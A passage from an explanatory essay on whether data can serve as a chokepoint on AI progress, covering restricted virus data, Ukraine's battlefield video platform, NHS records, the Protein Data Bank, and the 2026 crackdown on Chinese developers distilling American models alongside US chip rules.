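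The controls would cover only newly created data, since nobody can recall what is already public. They also depend on models needing detailed experimental results to learn dangerous skills. Some models already predict how well a virus will survive and spread from genetic sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that they would have to revise the levels if learning from sequences proved sufficient. A country that refused to join could also publish data that the others restrict. Even a scheme that worked perfectly would not restrict general AI, because the vast majority of biological data would stay open, as would all the text, code and images that language models mostly train on.

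### Stocks and flows

A country may also want to restrict data to get something in return. *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* distinguishes between a stock, which is a fixed collection such as an archive of satellite images, and a flow, which keeps growing as new data is produced. A developer no longer needs a stock once it has trained on the data, but it needs a flow for as long as the new data differs enough from the old to matter.

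The owner's power also depends on how the developer uses the data. If a model looks up records in a live database each time it answers a question, the owner can cut off access at any moment. If the developer uses the data to specialise an existing model, the developer needs the owner again only for updates, and a more capable model may not need them.

A flow of data gives its owner no power if too many others have the same data. Factory sensors constantly produce new data, but thousands of companies own the sensors, so no single institution can set terms for all of them. The essay's best example of a flow with a single owner comes from Ukraine.

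### Ukraine's combat video

In March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use the country's battlefield data to train AI for drones. The data includes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports more than two million hours of video, with over five terabytes added every day. The video is twice as long as the largest collection of first-person video for training robots.

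Allies can train models on the videos but can't take the videos away (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*). Developers send their training programs to a secure platform, much as scientists would under the proposal for virus data. A centre in the defence ministry manages access and can change or withdraw permission. Developers can take the trained model away, but its knowledge goes out of date as both armies change their equipment and tactics. For example, a model trained on footage from 2023 is much less useful against the electronic jamming of 2025.

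Ukraine has already bargained with this access. In August 2026, more than five months after Fedorov's announcement, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, the ministry's data platform. In return, Ukraine will be able to draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. But the UK government's *Joint declaration of intent* (2026) creates no legally binding obligations.

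Ukraine has limited leverage over its allies. It depends on them for weapons and money, so Steckler and Winter-Levy think that threatening to cut off their access to its data would probably backfire. If the terms became too strict, allies could invest in alternatives. The United States and Israel have their own combat data, though mostly from fighting much weaker opponents, and synthetic data is improving. US warships also produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and the navy captures only a tiny fraction of it. An end to the war would stop the flow of new data from Ukraine, and the existing archive would then lose value as it aged.

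If Ukraine withheld the videos, one ally's drones could become worse at recognising and following targets. This could not hold back general AI, because the leading general AI companies built their models without the footage.

### British health records

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) looks like another good candidate. It holds decades of medical histories for a large and varied population, and it adds to them every day. No American company could create an equivalent, because the United States has no national health service.

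But NHS records change much more slowly than a battlefield. *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* warns that a developer could learn so much from a single training run on all of them that it might not need updates for years. The NHS would keep its leverage only if developers had to train on its computers and return to it for each new use.

The essay also oversimplifies by treating the NHS as a single legal owner. According to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026), separate bodies, including family doctors' practices and hospital trusts, decide how others may use the records they hold. About 80 percent of patient data is in no standard format, and 5.69 percent of patients had opted out of research and planning uses by July 2026.

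These divisions make it hard for anyone to sell access to the whole collection, and they give several groups the power to object. Foresight is a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, as a chatbot predicts the next word. Its researchers trained it on records from 57 million people with identifying details removed. In June 2025, NHS England paused the project after doctors' representatives raised an objection about consent. They said nobody had told them that it used family doctors' data collected for COVID-19 research, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

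The government is trying to make access to the records easier. Its Health Data Research Service, with £500 million of public money and £100 million from the charity Wellcome, should be partly running by the end of 2026. The service's leaders told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry that they hoped to cut waiting times from months or years to weeks, with researchers applying through a "single front door". They don't plan to put all the records in one place, partly because the public would be uneasy. In June 2026 they had not decided how to charge companies. The government wants the records to attract investment in AI, so it has little interest in using them to slow AI down.

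A leak could end the bargaining early. UK Biobank, a research project, holds health data from 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026, data that approved researchers had downloaded from it appeared for sale online. Requiring records to stay on a secure system, as Ukraine does with its videos, protects them better than a contract with whoever holds a copy.

Withholding Britain's patient records would set back medical AI most, especially models that predict disease across a whole population. A general model can learn medicine from textbooks and journals, and a company that needed patient histories could look for them in other countries.

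### The Protein Data Bank

The most useful scientific datasets are often the hardest for a country to control. The Protein Data Bank, for example, is an open collection of protein structures that scientists around the world have worked out in laboratories. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' shapes. AlphaFold was a breakthrough in biology, and nobody could have quickly commissioned the data behind it.

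*How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* argues that scientists contribute to a database like this because it is open and international. If one country had claimed the collection, many of them would probably have published their structures elsewhere, making it less useful and a weaker chokepoint than it might seem.

It is also too late to restrict the existing protein structures, because anyone can keep a copy and they don't go out of date as combat video does. Scientists could agree to withhold new ones, as the proposal for virus data would have them do in a few dangerous cases. But a general embargo would mainly hurt biology, since developers can train a language model without AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

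### Copying a rival through its answers

The answers of leading AI models may be the best example of a renewable dataset with few owners. A developer that is behind can catch up through distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model many questions and training on the answers. The answers can include worked solutions, code and records of how the model carried out a long task, giving the developer examples that would otherwise take many experts to write.

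Training on a stronger model's answers can also be very cheap. At $25 per million tokens, a trailing developer could buy a million answers of 2,000 tokens each for $50,000, which would give it two billion tokens of advanced training material. It would still need chips to train its model, but it would avoid much of the work of finding out which examples are useful.

Dwarkesh Patel uses distillation to argue that data is the main driver of AI progress. His Dwarkesh Podcast essay cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He points out that followers can copy data through a leader's public service but can't see the leader's training settings or small design improvements. If those hidden improvements mattered most, catching up should be harder than it is.

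The argument supports the claim that followers gain a great deal from data, but it provides much less evidence about how the leader got ahead. A strong model's answers depend on everything used to build it, including its algorithms and compute, so a follower that trains on those answers gets some of the benefit of a better algorithm without learning what it was. Training methods also spread in other ways, such as through published technical reports and researchers who change jobs. The small gap is therefore weaker evidence for Patel's view than Patel and Han's controlled experiment is.

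When a leading company releases a better model, the answers a follower has already collected become outdated, and the follower has to collect new ones. The leading companies therefore control a continuing supply of data, as Ukraine does, but they sell theirs to the public. A company can close suspicious accounts or limit how many questions each customer may ask, but a follower can spread its questions over many accounts, and strict limits would also annoy paying customers.

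### The crackdown of 2026

Chinese developers have relied on distillation partly because US export controls limit their supply of chips. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that these developers were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, November 2026).

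OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with stronger safeguards, which may have delayed at least one model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by November 26. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This evidence is thin because the source is anonymous, the delay at that point was a matter of weeks, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it the safeguards caused. Still, it is more than anyone has published about the effect of a copyright lawsuit or a data strike on a frontier developer.

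The US government introduced a new rule in the same month, but it restricts chips. Since November 19, companies have needed a licence to give Chinese developers large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Z.AI's source said this could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter. These forecasts were made when the rule was a week old, but they suggest that losing chips would delay a Chinese developer more than losing access to American models' answers has so far.

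Limits on chips and limits on model outputs also reinforce each other. Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from a rival's large training runs, so a government that restricts only chips leaves a way around its limits. A developer that loses access to a rival's outputs has to produce more of its own data, either by paying experts or by running its own models on problems, which takes chips.

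Another way to adapt is to improve a model's design. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. Z.AI may have been working on this design anyway, but shortages encourage this kind of improvement.

Limits on distillation mainly affect companies that are behind. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy, so it can continue at the same speed while its rivals fall further behind. A longer lead might make OpenAI and Anthropic more willing to slow down, since they would have less reason to fear being overtaken. But their safeguards against distillation don't commit them to slowing down, and the sales those safeguards protect help pay for their next models.
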